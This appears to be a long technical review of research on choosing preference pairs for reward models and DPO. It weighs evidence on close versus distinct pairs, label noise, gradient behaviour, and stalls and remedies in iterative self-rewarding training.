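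A judge can also be very consistent about answers that a reward model scores as nearly equal. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, took 512 pairs from Anthropic's released training data, asked GPT-4 to judge each one 12 times, and sorted the pairs into fifths by the difference between their reward-model scores. In the fifth with the smallest differences, GPT-4 preferred the same answer at least 10 times out of 12 for about 60% of pairs. If it had a 55% chance of picking the better answer each time, only about 5% of pairs would have been that lopsided.

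GPT-4 either detected differences that the reward model missed or had consistent preferences of its own. It agreed with the crowdworkers' labels less than half the time in this group, which suggests that its own preferences played a part or that the labels were poor. In the fifth with the largest differences, more than half the pairs got unanimous votes and agreement with the labels was 83%. Repeated votes from one judge therefore show what that judge prefers, but not necessarily which answer is better.

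Biases that annotators share do the most damage when the gap in quality is small. Suppose a shorter answer is better by 0.2, but annotators like length enough to add 0.3 to the longer one. They will choose the shorter answer only 47.5% of the time, and collecting more votes will make the wrong result look more certain. If the shorter answer were better by 2, the same bias would only lower its share from 88% to 85%.

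Lin and colleagues also calculated how many labels it takes to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. It takes 35 labels when 90% of people agree, 81 when 70% do, and 97 when people are evenly split. With a 55% preference, even 97 labels would leave the winner in doubt, since the ten-point margin extends down to 45%. They considered collecting this many labels an unacceptable amount of work and looked for ways to filter the data instead.

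Random errors are less harmful because they average out over many labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a share of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Reversing 30% of labels turns an 88% preference into 65% and a 73% preference into 59%, as though the gap between the responses had shrunk from 2 to 0.63 in the first case and from 1 to 0.37 in the second. With 30% reversed, the reward models still reached 79–95% of their best accuracy, and they concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong.

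That measure makes the models look better than they are, since guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 79% of it by scoring only 55%. But 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. The reward models mainly became less confident, with predicted preferences moving towards 50%. So noisy labels on close pairs can still teach a reward model something if there are enough of them and the errors are random.

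### Experiments that favour small gaps

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested which pairs to label over several rounds of DPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then had this policy write eight answers to each new instruction, which gives 28 pairs. For each pair they calculated the DPO margin, which measures how much more the policy has come to favour one answer over the other. They picked the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. PairRM, a model that compares two answers directly, supplied the labels instead of people. The team then compared the trained policies' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

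In a single round, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins beat random selection, and choosing those with the largest margins did worse than random. A second selection method ranked pairs across the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the policy significantly worse, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins to a set without them made it better.

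Over three rounds, with 5,000 labelled pairs in each, the policy trained on pairs with small margins kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved moderately for a round or two and then declined. The best small-margin policy also beat one that used the same 30,000 instructions in a single round, so the gain came partly from generating new answers each round.

These results are good evidence for labelling pairs the policy hasn't learned to separate, but weak evidence for labelling pairs that are close in quality. The policy's margin was a poor guide to quality: it favored PairRM's winner in 63% of the pairs chosen for large margins within an instruction and 55% of those chosen for small ones. Many small-margin pairs may have contained one good answer and one bad one that the policy could not yet tell apart.

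PairRM also removed the main disadvantage of close pairs, which is that an annotator's choice between them would be nearly random. A fixed model picks the same winner every time, however similar the two answers are. Yang and colleagues note that they counted every pair as costing the same to label, although annotators find some pairs harder than others. If people had supplied the labels, small-margin pairs could have been slower to judge and less reliably labeled. The team's policies also improved when judged by GPT-4, which makes it less likely that they had merely learned PairRM's quirks, but doesn't show how the method would handle noisy human labels.

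The team also tested how to spread 30,000 instructions over the three rounds. Using 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 gave a 13.5% win rate against GPT-4's answers, as judged by GPT-4. An even split gave 13.1%, and the reverse order gave 12.1%. The even split did slightly better when PairRM was the judge. Yang and colleagues suggest that early labels are worth more because they improve the policy that writes all the later answers. Kim and colleagues' theory implies that later labels are worth more, but it assumes ideal conditions, and the differences here are small.

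*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also selects pairs with small DPO margins from preference datasets and reports better data efficiency and alignment.

### Experiments that favour large gaps

Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with human labels. They trained a reward model on about 120,000 of Anthropic's released comparisons and sorted those comparisons by the size of the difference between the model's two scores. They then trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90%, and others on random subsets of the same sizes. They trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare its answers on 512 test prompts with the ones crowdworkers had chosen. The table gives the best win rate for each method. In the last row, DPO replaces the reward model.

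| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The random subsets are a fairer comparison than the full data, because both kinds of subset had several chances to produce a good result and the full data had one. The large-gap subsets beat the random subsets by 6 to 11 points. With 512 prompts, a difference between two win rates has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the smallest of the four gains could be partly luck, but all four are positive. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

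Reward models trained only on pairs with large gaps ranked the test answers about as accurately as models trained on random subsets. Their score differences were wider, which Lin and colleagues count as higher "calibrated accuracy", but this is an increase in confidence. The policies may have improved because the reward signal was more decisive. The 3-billion-parameter policy did best with only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps, but the two 7-billion-parameter policies did best with 50% or 60%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop at 40% to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference from such uniform data.

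Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. With one label per pair, the training loss differs from the loss that very many labels would give, and they conclude that wide gaps reduce this error. In their derivation, the squared error for a single pair is (1 − p)²d², which is zero for a tie, peaks at a gap of about 1.3, and then falls. The error is therefore smaller at a gap of 3 than at a gap of 1, but it is smaller still at a gap of 0.2.

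Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, measured the gap by counting instructions. Their prompts contained several constraints, such as a word limit, and GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against each one. The gap was the number of constraints on which the two answers differed. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 5,000 pairs of each type and tested it on two benchmarks of multi-turn instructions:

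| Training pairs | Constraints met (SysBench) | Instructions fully met (SysBench) | Accuracy on the first turn (Multi-IF) | Accuracy on the third turn (Multi-IF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (gap of 3 or more) | 83.2% | 69.9% | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Medium (gap of 2) | 82.9% | 70.3% | 75.5% | 59.8% |
| Hard (gap of 1) | 80.9% | 67.7% | 75.1% | 59.4% |

Training on the easy pairs gave scores about 1.5 to 2 points higher than training on the hard ones on every measure shown. The medium pairs matched the easy ones on SysBench but scored nearly as low as the hard ones on Multi-IF, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily with the gap. Huang and colleagues argue that wide gaps are less sensitive to mistakes by the model that checks the constraints. If two answers differ on only one constraint, a single mistake can erase or reverse the preference, but not if they differ on three.

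Their method also widens the gap between two answers without improving either one. If the chosen answer breaks a limit of 200 words, a language model rewrites the prompt to require at least 200, which the answer satisfies. Once the model has reversed every constraint the chosen answer broke, that answer meets all the constraints in the new prompt, and the other answer fails every constraint on which the two differ. A pair whose scores differed by one point can then differ by five. This only works for constraints with clear opposites, so it wouldn't help with a request for a moving poem.

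Other studies find that training on some hard pairs lowers performance. In *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO on 20,000 easy pairs from Anthropic's data reached an average reward score of 1.907, compared with 1.859 for DPO on all 80,000 pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models learned examples in a consistent order from run to run, and that overly difficult examples lowered performance for four language models on two datasets. They argue that the difficulty at which examples become harmful depends on the model's capacity. The experiments by Yang, Lin and Huang and their colleagues all used policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they may understate what larger models can learn from close pairs.

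*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* seems to give the most striking evidence against close pairs. The researchers sorted Anthropic's training data by how much higher, on average, ten reward models scored the crowdworker's choice than the other response. They then split the data into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, where the average score difference was around zero, had about 50% accuracy on validation data. Accuracy was even lower for the models trained on the bottom two tenths, where the original ten had scored the crowdworker's choice below the other response.

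However, the ten models had trained on the labels the researchers were sorting. This method groups together pairs whose labels neither support nor contradict what the models learned from the rest of the data. A new model trained only on those pairs can't recover the patterns that predict most validation labels, so the design almost guarantees accuracy close to 50%. The experiment is good evidence that such labels can't train a reward model on their own, but weaker evidence about what they add to a larger set. Training on the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps didn't give the best results either, so those pairs aren't necessarily the most useful.

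### Why the experiments conflict

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) traces the conflict to two ways of measuring the gap. Some researchers measure it by the difference in an outside reward model's scores and find that large gaps help, while others use the policy's own DPO margin and find that small ones help. A pair with one excellent and one poor answer can have a wide score difference and still have a DPO margin near zero if the policy hasn't learned to prefer the better answer. The paper proposes ranking pairs by their *alignment potential*, the outside score difference minus the DPO margin. This favours pairs with clear differences in quality that the policy hasn't yet learned, which are useful by both calculations above. *Less is More* (2025) also combines the two measures, but favours pairs with large margins on both.

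| Study | Measure of the gap | Source of the labels | Better pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Policy's DPO margin | PairRM | Small gap |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model's score difference | Crowdworkers | Large gap |
| Lin and colleagues, DPO test | DPO margin of a policy already trained on the data | Crowdworkers | Large gap |
| Huang and colleagues | Number of constraints on which the answers differ | GPT-4o-mini | Large gap |

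The measure explains much of the conflict but not all of it, because Lin and colleagues also found that large DPO margins help. They measured margins with a policy that had already trained on the labelled pairs, so a small margin can mean that the policy failed to learn a pair, perhaps because its label was noise. Yang and colleagues measured margins before anyone had labelled the pairs, when a small margin meant only that the policy was uncertain. Their labels also came from a model that labelled consistently, while the crowdworkers' labels were often inconsistent. DPO margins are therefore more useful for choosing which pairs to label than for judging the labels afterwards.

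*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. To avoid the problem of measuring the gap between answers, it assumed access to an *oracle*, a reward model that gives the true scores. Easier pairs gave better results in all three cases, especially for small models, and the advantage remained when the scores were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on all the data.

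If this holds up, noisy measurement can't be the only reason that close pairs do worse. Another plausible reason is that they contain little to learn, as the gain formula implies, but the advantage for small models also fits Gao and colleagues' account of limited capacity. The result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because Wibisono and colleagues ranked pairs by true quality and ignored what the policy had already learned. The fivefold saving they report from using a fifth of the pairs is also in training costs rather than labels, since a developer can only choose the easiest fifth after estimating the gap in every pair. To save labels as well, the developer would need a reward model that can estimate the gap before annotators see the pairs.

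### Anthropic's equal-size experiment

The research on selecting pairs mostly uses stand-ins for annotators or filters old datasets. Anthropic's equal-size experiment, described earlier, used fresh human labels and is closer to what developers do. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on an even mixture of base, best-of-n and weekly comparisons to the one trained on base comparisons alone, even though Anthropic's reward model was least accurate on the later comparisons.

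Something other than the closeness of its pairs must have helped the mixture. The equal-gap equivalents for the three sets (1.05, 0.85 and 0.71) allow a rough check. On these figures, the average label in the mixture carries 8% more information than the average label in the base set, but the gain from following it is 28% smaller. By the team's fitted formula, halving the training data lowers accuracy by about one point, so 8% more information would add roughly a tenth of a point. That is far too little to explain a clear preference for the mixture, and the gain formula predicts that the mixture should do worse.

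Several other things differed between the two datasets. The later answers scored higher, so the mixture taught the reward model about answers of the quality the policy would reach during training. They also came from more models, which made the data more varied, and some pairs compared different snapshots, which may have widened the quality gaps within those pairs. The team took the reinforcement learning prompts from each dataset's own comparisons, so the two policies also trained on different prompts. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons between a better model's answers are worth collecting, even when people find them harder to judge. It can't establish how much a label on a close pair is worth compared with a label on a distinct pair from the same model.

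### Which mistakes matter

Meta reported that its reward models did much better on "significantly better" pairs than on "negligibly better / unsure" ones, and wrote that accuracy on the more distinct pairs "matters the most" for improving its chat model. It gave no experiment to support this, but a calculation from its helpfulness model's accuracies does. Ranking the worse answer higher loses the difference between the two scores. The estimated difference is about 1.43 for an average "significantly better" pair and 0.19 for one of the closest pairs. Removing one mistake in a hundred on the clearest pairs therefore helps as much as removing seven or eight in a hundred on the closest.

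Besides having a ceiling, accuracy is a poor summary of a reward model because it counts all mistakes equally. Two reward models can have the same accuracy when one makes its mistakes on near-ties and the other confuses good answers with bad ones, but the policy trained with the second will be much worse.

Best-of-n sampling is compatible with Meta's view, even though the best few answers out of 16 are usually close together, because most of the improvement doesn't require ranking those answers correctly. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 answers exceeds the second best by only 0.48 on average, while two random answers differ by 1.13. A reward model that identified the top four answers and picked among them at random would raise the average score by 1.20, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from rejecting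 the weaker answers, and the rest comes from telling the four best apart.

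## What close pairs do to further training

Training on a pair of nearly equal answers can fail to improve the policy because the update is too small to matter or because chance decides its direction. The formula for a DPO update distinguishes these two problems, and several teams have looked for both in models that train on their own answers over many rounds. Some of the plateaus they found have little to do with close pairs.

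### The DPO update on a close pair

DPO lowers its loss by changing the policy's parameters θ in small steps. For one pair, with *w* the chosen answer, *l* the rejected one and *m* the DPO margin, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta m)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(l)\big)$$

The factor 1 − σ(βm) is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the policy learns the pair. At β = 0.1, it is 0.5 for a margin of 0, 0.27 for a margin of 10 and 0.05 for a margin of 30. The last bracket gives the direction, combining the parameter change that makes the chosen answer more probable with the one that makes the rejected answer less probable.

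Developers who run DPO in rounds usually reset the reference model to the latest policy at the start of each round, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. At that point, a pair's closeness in quality can weaken the update only through the update's direction or the pair's label.

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, so the terms for any opening the two answers share are identical and cancel. Identical answers produce no gradient. If two solutions to an arithmetic problem match up to one wrong digit, the gradient comes only from that digit and the text after it. This gradient may be small, but it bears directly on the mistake.

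Paraphrases such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" differ starting with the first word, so the gradient need not be small, but the policy can learn only a word order from it. Over many such pairs, the updates cancel out if the judge's preferences are random, but if the judge consistently prefers one style, the policy learns that style.

Random labels cause trouble even when the answers differ a great deal. Suppose a share *p* of people prefer answer A to answer B, and *m* is the margin in favour of A. Averaged over the people who might label the pair, the gradient is

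$$-\beta\,\big(p-\sigma(\beta m)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(B)\big)$$

At the start of a round, the average push is proportional to p − 1/2, but each label pushes with strength 1/2 towards one of the two answers. The table shows the consequences under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Score gap | Share who prefer the better answer | Average push at the start | Labels needed for the average push to match the random part | Margin at which the average push stops (β = 0.1) |
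|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.05 | about 100 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.12 | about 16 | 5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | about 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.38 | 1 | 20 |

The labels in the fourth column can come from different pairs, as long as those pairs push the policy in the same direction. Otherwise each pair has only one label, which looks unanimous, so DPO keeps widening the margin in favour of the preferred response even if the annotator chose at random. Training for only one pass over the data limits this.

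Collecting more labels averages out random preferences but can't restore a vanished gradient. A developer could tell the two problems apart by recording the size of each pair's gradient. This size falls if the answers converge and stays about the same if only the labels become random.

### The stall in self-rewarding training

Wang and colleagues argue that the gradient does vanish in *self-rewarding* training, in which one language model writes the answers and also grades them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 instructions with good answers and on 1,871 examples of graded answers. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers per prompt for about 5,000 new prompts, scored each answer out of five, and trained by DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for each prompt. A separate judge, GPT-4o mini, scored the pairs from every round, and the ninefold fall in the score gap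 reported earlier is based on its scores.

Their theorem connects this fall to the gradient. If *h* is the model's internal representation of an answer, then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi(w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(l)\big\| \le C\,\big\|h_w-h_l\big\|$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on the pair. When the two representations converge, the right-hand side goes to zero and the direction of the DPO update goes with it. Wang and colleagues describe a vicious circle, in which more similar answers make worse training data, which in turn makes it harder to produce distinct answers.

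The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gradient. It rules out a large gradient for nearly identical representations, but it doesn't guarantee a large or useful one for representations that are far apart. The proof shows that C is finite for each pair, but C could still grow from round to round as the pairs and the model change. The proof also assumes that text is continuous and that a fixed function maps it to representations, whereas text is discrete and a language model's representations change as its parameters are trained. Finally, the measurements used cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors, so it can approach 1 while the distance in the theorem stays well above zero.

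As part of their argument, Wang and colleagues say that closer answers bring the margin towards zero and the DPO weight towards 0.5. But the margin starts each round at zero for distinct pairs too, because the reference model is the policy from the previous round. They also expect their remedy to keep the margin large and positive, but in the DPO formula a large positive margin reduces the weight and so weakens the update.

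Their own results are a better test. Both benchmarks below use GPT-4o as the judge and measure how often it prefers the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from real users.

| Model and grader | Benchmark | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, own grades | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 5.96% | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
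| Llama 8B, own grades | Arena-Hard | 6.3% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Llama 8B, AutoJ-13B grades | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 5.96% | 14.31% | 22.80% | 28.07% | 28.94% |
| Llama 8B, AutoJ-13B grades | Arena-Hard | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 70B, own grades | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 12.80% | 22.92% | 28.20% | 29.88% | 32.91% |
| Llama 70B, own grades | Arena-Hard | 13.0% | 26.2% | 29.2% | 34.8% | 38.9% |

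The 8B model kept improving on AlpacaEval while its gap shrank ninefold. The last round added 2.6 points, about half as many as the first, so the gains shrank much less than the gap did. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 9.4% to 8.8%, well within the confidence interval of about ±1.3 points. These results are consistent with a slowdown but don't show that training collapsed. The 70B model also slowed sharply but kept improving, gaining 13.2 points on Arena-Hard in its first round and between 3.0 and 5.6 in each later one. Wang and colleagues tracked the gap only for the 8B model, so it is unknown whether the 70B model's answers stayed further apart.

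The one clear failure was a 3B model, whose win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 2.86% to 3.42% over the four rounds. It gained almost nothing even in the first round, so convergence over later rounds is a poor explanation for the failure.

### How much a weak judge explains

Some evidence suggests that a model that grades its own answers may simply choose its pairs badly. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 8B model's own grades with those of AutoJ-13B, a separate model built for evaluation, ordinary self-rewarding reached 28.94% on AlpacaEval instead of 19.69%. Its Arena-Hard score rose in every round and ended at 13.8%. The smaller AutoJ-6B helped much less, with scores of 22.36% on AlpacaEval and 10.0% on Arena-Hard.

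*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports another comparison of judges, with the answers and the number of rounds held fixed. Using a specialised judge improved results over self-grading, but using a larger general-purpose language model did not. A 7B Mistral model trained for one round on its own answers had a win rate of 22.5% on AlpacaEval when it graded the answers itself, 19.6% when the larger model graded them, and 25% when the judge was PairRM, which only compares answers. On Arena-Hard the win rates were 14.5%, 13.9% and 18.8% respectively.

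Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, had Mistral-7B grade its own answers to about 60,000 prompts on a five-point scale, and about 80% of the answers got a 4. Such a judge can pick out only the occasional answer it grades differently, and that answer may not be any better or worse than the rest. Self-rewarding did not improve the model in their experiments, where win rates over three rounds were 17.9%, 18.5% and 17.6%. Wang and colleagues also used a 7B Mistral model, but its win rate rose from 15.09% after one round to 27.58% after four. The teams prepared their models differently, and the graded examples may have made Wang and colleagues' model a better judge.

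A poor judge can also exaggerate the narrowing. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of seven answers exceeds the worst by 2.70 standard deviations on average, but only if the judge ranks them perfectly. If the judge's errors start out as large as the real differences and stay that size while the differences shrink, the errors determine more and more of the rankings. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers then falls ninefold by the time the spread of quality has fallen about 3.5-fold. So the fall in the measured gap may well overstate how much the answers converged.

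The five-point scale may also exaggerate the fall. GPT-4o mini used the same scoring instructions as the 8B model. Two good answers that both earn a 4 have a gap of zero, even if one is noticeably better.

None of this proves that a weak judge caused the fall, because Wang and colleagues report the gap only for pairs that the model graded itself. The most useful missing measurement is the gap at each iteration for pairs that AutoJ-13B chose. If the gap fell much less with the better judge, grading errors would explain much of the ninefold fall. If it fell as far, the answers did converge in quality, and the 8B model still kept improving.

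### Taking rejected answers from the original model

Wang and colleagues' remedy has two parts. *Anchored rejection*, described earlier, takes the rejected answer from the original model if the worst of that model's seven answers scores below the current policy's worst. *Future-guided choice* first trains a temporary policy on these pairs. If the temporary policy's best answer scores higher than the current policy's best, that answer becomes the chosen one. The current policy then trains again on the improved pairs, so each round takes two DPO runs instead of one.

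Sorting the results for the 8B model by DPO runs makes the comparison fair. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Method | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 10.99% | 15.71% | 17.08% | 19.69% |
| Anchored rejection only | 11.61% | 19.69% | 27.20% | 29.06% |
| Full method | – | 19.07% | – | 29.44% |

Anchored rejection accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The full method reaches that improvement in two rounds instead of four, so it needs half as many prompts, but it does no better on this measure for the same number of DPO runs. On Arena-Hard, the full method scored slightly higher, 14.6% against 13.4%, but the difference is within the confidence intervals.

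The first run serves as a control. The current policy and the original model are still the same, so anchored rejection only takes the worst of fourteen answers instead of the worst of seven, which made hardly any difference. The benefit appeared once the two models had diverged, as expected if it comes from the difference between them.

It is still unclear how the difference helps. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to a stronger gradient. But an answer from a weaker model is also more likely to actually be worse, so anchoring makes the labels more accurate, even when the judge can barely rank the current policy's own answers. The experiment with AutoJ-13B partly supports this explanation, since a better judge alone brought ordinary self-rewarding to nearly the same AlpacaEval win rate as the full method. After the benchmark corrected for answer length, however, ordinary self-rewarding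 with the better judge had a win rate of 19.59%, against 27.94% for the full method.

Taking the two answers from very different sources isn't enough. Wang and colleagues also tested SPIN, which takes the chosen answer from an existing dataset and the rejected answer from the current policy. The 8B model never got beyond 6.83% on AlpacaEval, and a variant that used the policy's lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one reached only 7.20%. Wang and colleagues blame the fixed chosen answers, which can't improve along with the policy.

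The remedy also made little difference to the 70B model, whose AlpacaEval win rate was 33.66% with it and 32.91% without it. Wang and colleagues caution that their method amplifies whatever improvement ordinary self-rewarding brings, so it cannot help when there is none. The 3B model fits this description. With the remedy, its raw win rate rose to 8.20%, but its length-controlled win rate was 3.41%, about the same as without it.

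### Narrowing the gap on purpose

Xu and colleagues did the opposite and made the pairs closer in later rounds, without using a judge. They told the policy to write a response that merits 10 out of 10 as the chosen answer and one that merits a lower score as the rejected answer. The lower score was 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. (Their description of the method gives 9 for the third round, but their tables give 7.) They reasoned that a policy soon learns to separate good answers from bad ones and then learns nothing more from easy pairs.

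They tested this on Mistral-7B by keeping the lower score at 3 in every round. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were:

| Target score for rejected answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in every round | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |
| 3, then 5, then 7 | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |

The final difference of 2.2 points is only about one standard error on a benchmark of 805 prompts, or somewhat more because both policies answered the same prompts. The raw win rates differ more clearly, at 24.9% against 21.4%. These results are reasonable evidence that narrowing the gap did no harm, and weaker evidence that it helped.

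Xu and colleagues also scored the answers with a separate public reward model. The average scores of both chosen and rejected answers rose over the rounds, and the gap between them shrank, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In one experiment the policy improved as the gap shrank, but in the other a method that kept the gap open performed much better.

Differences in label reliability explain much of the contradiction. Xu and colleagues' policy produced each rejected answer in response to a request for a worse one, so the label didn't depend on telling two similar answers apart. The quality gap also shrank by a chosen amount and never came near zero. In ordinary self-rewarding, both answers respond to the same request, the judge has to find the difference, and nothing stops the gap from closing completely. The results are compatible if moderately close pairs with reliable labels are useful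 and very close pairs with unreliable labels are not. This explanation also fits the finding that selecting pairs with small DPO margins works when a fixed model supplies the labels.

Xu and colleagues also had to reduce the learning rate over successive rounds in both arms of their test, so their result may not hold for a developer who trains on hard pairs without reducing it.

### Plateaus with other causes

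Gains can also fade in rounds where every pair has a wide gap and a correct label. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 70B on school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round the policy wrote 30 solutions per problem, and each training pair had one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. Accuracy on new problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over four rounds, with gains of 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points.

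Pang and colleagues suggest that this plateau comes from the fixed set of about 7,500 problems, which the policy saw in every round. Close pairs and random labels can't explain it. One round of training on twice as many pairs from the same problems gave 74.8%, while a second round with new solutions gave 78.0%, so new answers from a better policy helped more than extra pairs from the old one.

As the policy improves, it also runs out of mistakes to learn from. The team raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds to try to get enough wrong solutions, and dropped problems that still had none. If the policy solves a problem 98% of the time, 30 attempts have about a 45% chance of including any wrong solution, and usually there will be just one. The team reused solutions to make up to ten pairs per problem, so the dataset can stay the same size while containing fewer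 distinct mistakes each round. In right-or-wrong tasks, this shortage of mistakes occurs instead of a narrowing quality gap within pairs.

The loss function also contributed. Pang and colleagues added a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. Without it, a single round reached 61.8% instead of 73.1%, and the probability of the chosen answers fell during training. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same loss over several rounds and also found it better than plain DPO.

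If the two answers are nearly identical, the DPO part of the gradient cancels, but the extra term still makes the chosen answer more probable. Training then amounts to imitating the policy's own best answers, which is a weaker signal, at least when the policy does its own grading. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 8B model trained to imitate its highest-scoring answers peaked at 7.33% on AlpacaEval and fell to 5.59% by the fourth round.

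**Saturation.** Training can stall because of the weight instead of the direction if developers keep the original reference model in every round. The appendix to *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), on models that handle both images and text, considers chosen answers that the reference model would almost never write. As the policy learns to write them, the margin becomes very large. At β = 0.1, a margin of 50 leaves a weight of 0.007, and learning on that pair practically stops. The risk is highest in later rounds, when answers are furthest from the original model. Resetting the reference model at each stage prevents this, so saturation is an unlikely cause of the slowdown that Wang and colleagues observed.

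Shen and colleagues found that iterative DPO makes answers longer, which can eventually lower performance and prevent further gains. In a single round, they compared training on other models' answers with training on the policy's own, using PairRM as the judge in both cases. Training on the policy's own answers gave a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval, 25.2% against 16.4%, but the average answer grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. After correcting for length, the win rates were 23.7% and 20.8%. More rounds made answers even longer.

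They trace the problem to similarity within pairs. The two answers in a pair scored 0.86 for similarity when the policy had written both and 0.64 when they came from other models, where 1 means the same content. The policy also assigned almost equal probability to its own chosen and rejected answers. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that forcing a model to separate two such answers produces a gradient that is too large, whereas Wang and colleagues infer from the similarity that the gradient vanishes. Measuring the gradient directly would give stronger evidence than either argument.

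A simpler explanation for the length is judge bias, which distorts labels most on close pairs. If a judge slightly favours longer answers, length decides more of the labels as pairs become closer. Anchored rejection doesn't remove this risk. With AutoJ-13B as the judge, Wang and colleagues' full method raised the raw win rate from 31.30% to 35.40% between its two rounds, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87%.

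Shen and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that its target margin depends on how strongly the reference model already favours the chosen answer. Longer answers tend to be less probable, so the change usually gives a pair more weight when the chosen answer is the shorter one. They also added a term that favours the chosen answer, similar to Pang and colleagues'. On AlpacaEval, their method scored 45.3% with Llama 3 8B, with answers averaging 1,977 characters, while a competing iterative method scored 39.9% with answers averaging 2,066 characters. Their method beat the competitor by a similar amount with the 7B Mistral model, but its answers were longer.

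### Looking for better answers

Anchored rejection maintains the quality gap within pairs by adding worse answers. As the policy improves, these pairs increasingly train it to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. Exploration methods look for answers that the policy rarely writes, some of which may be better than its usual ones. If they find better answers, the gap widens because the preferred answers are better, and the policy can learn more from these pairs than from pairs with worse rejected answers.

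A stronger model's answers could do this easily, but they may be too different from anything the policy would write. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, with 7 and 2 billion parameters, compared with about 25 for a policy at the end of an RLHF run. Shen and colleagues' single-round experiment also favours the policy's own answers, even though they were much more alike than the answers from other models.

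Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, examined whether a policy can find better answers just by sampling from itself in every round. They treat preference training as a game in which two policies each try to write the answers that people prefer, which also allows for cyclic preferences. They prove that INPO, an existing method of this kind, can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. The problem arises when the starting model almost never writes a particular good answer. A policy that samples only from itself won't produce that answer, so annotators can't prefer it.

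The proof describes a worst case. With *n* samples per round over *T* rounds, INPO fails with probability at least 1 − δ if 4n(T + 1) is smaller than δe^(1/(4β)). In the INPO experiments β was 0.0025 or less, so the exponential is at least e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³, and no developer could collect enough samples to escape this bound. Yet INPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval from 34.8% to 53.7% in three rounds. Ordinary prompts evidently offer many improvements that are easy to find, and the theorem matters most for prompts that don't.

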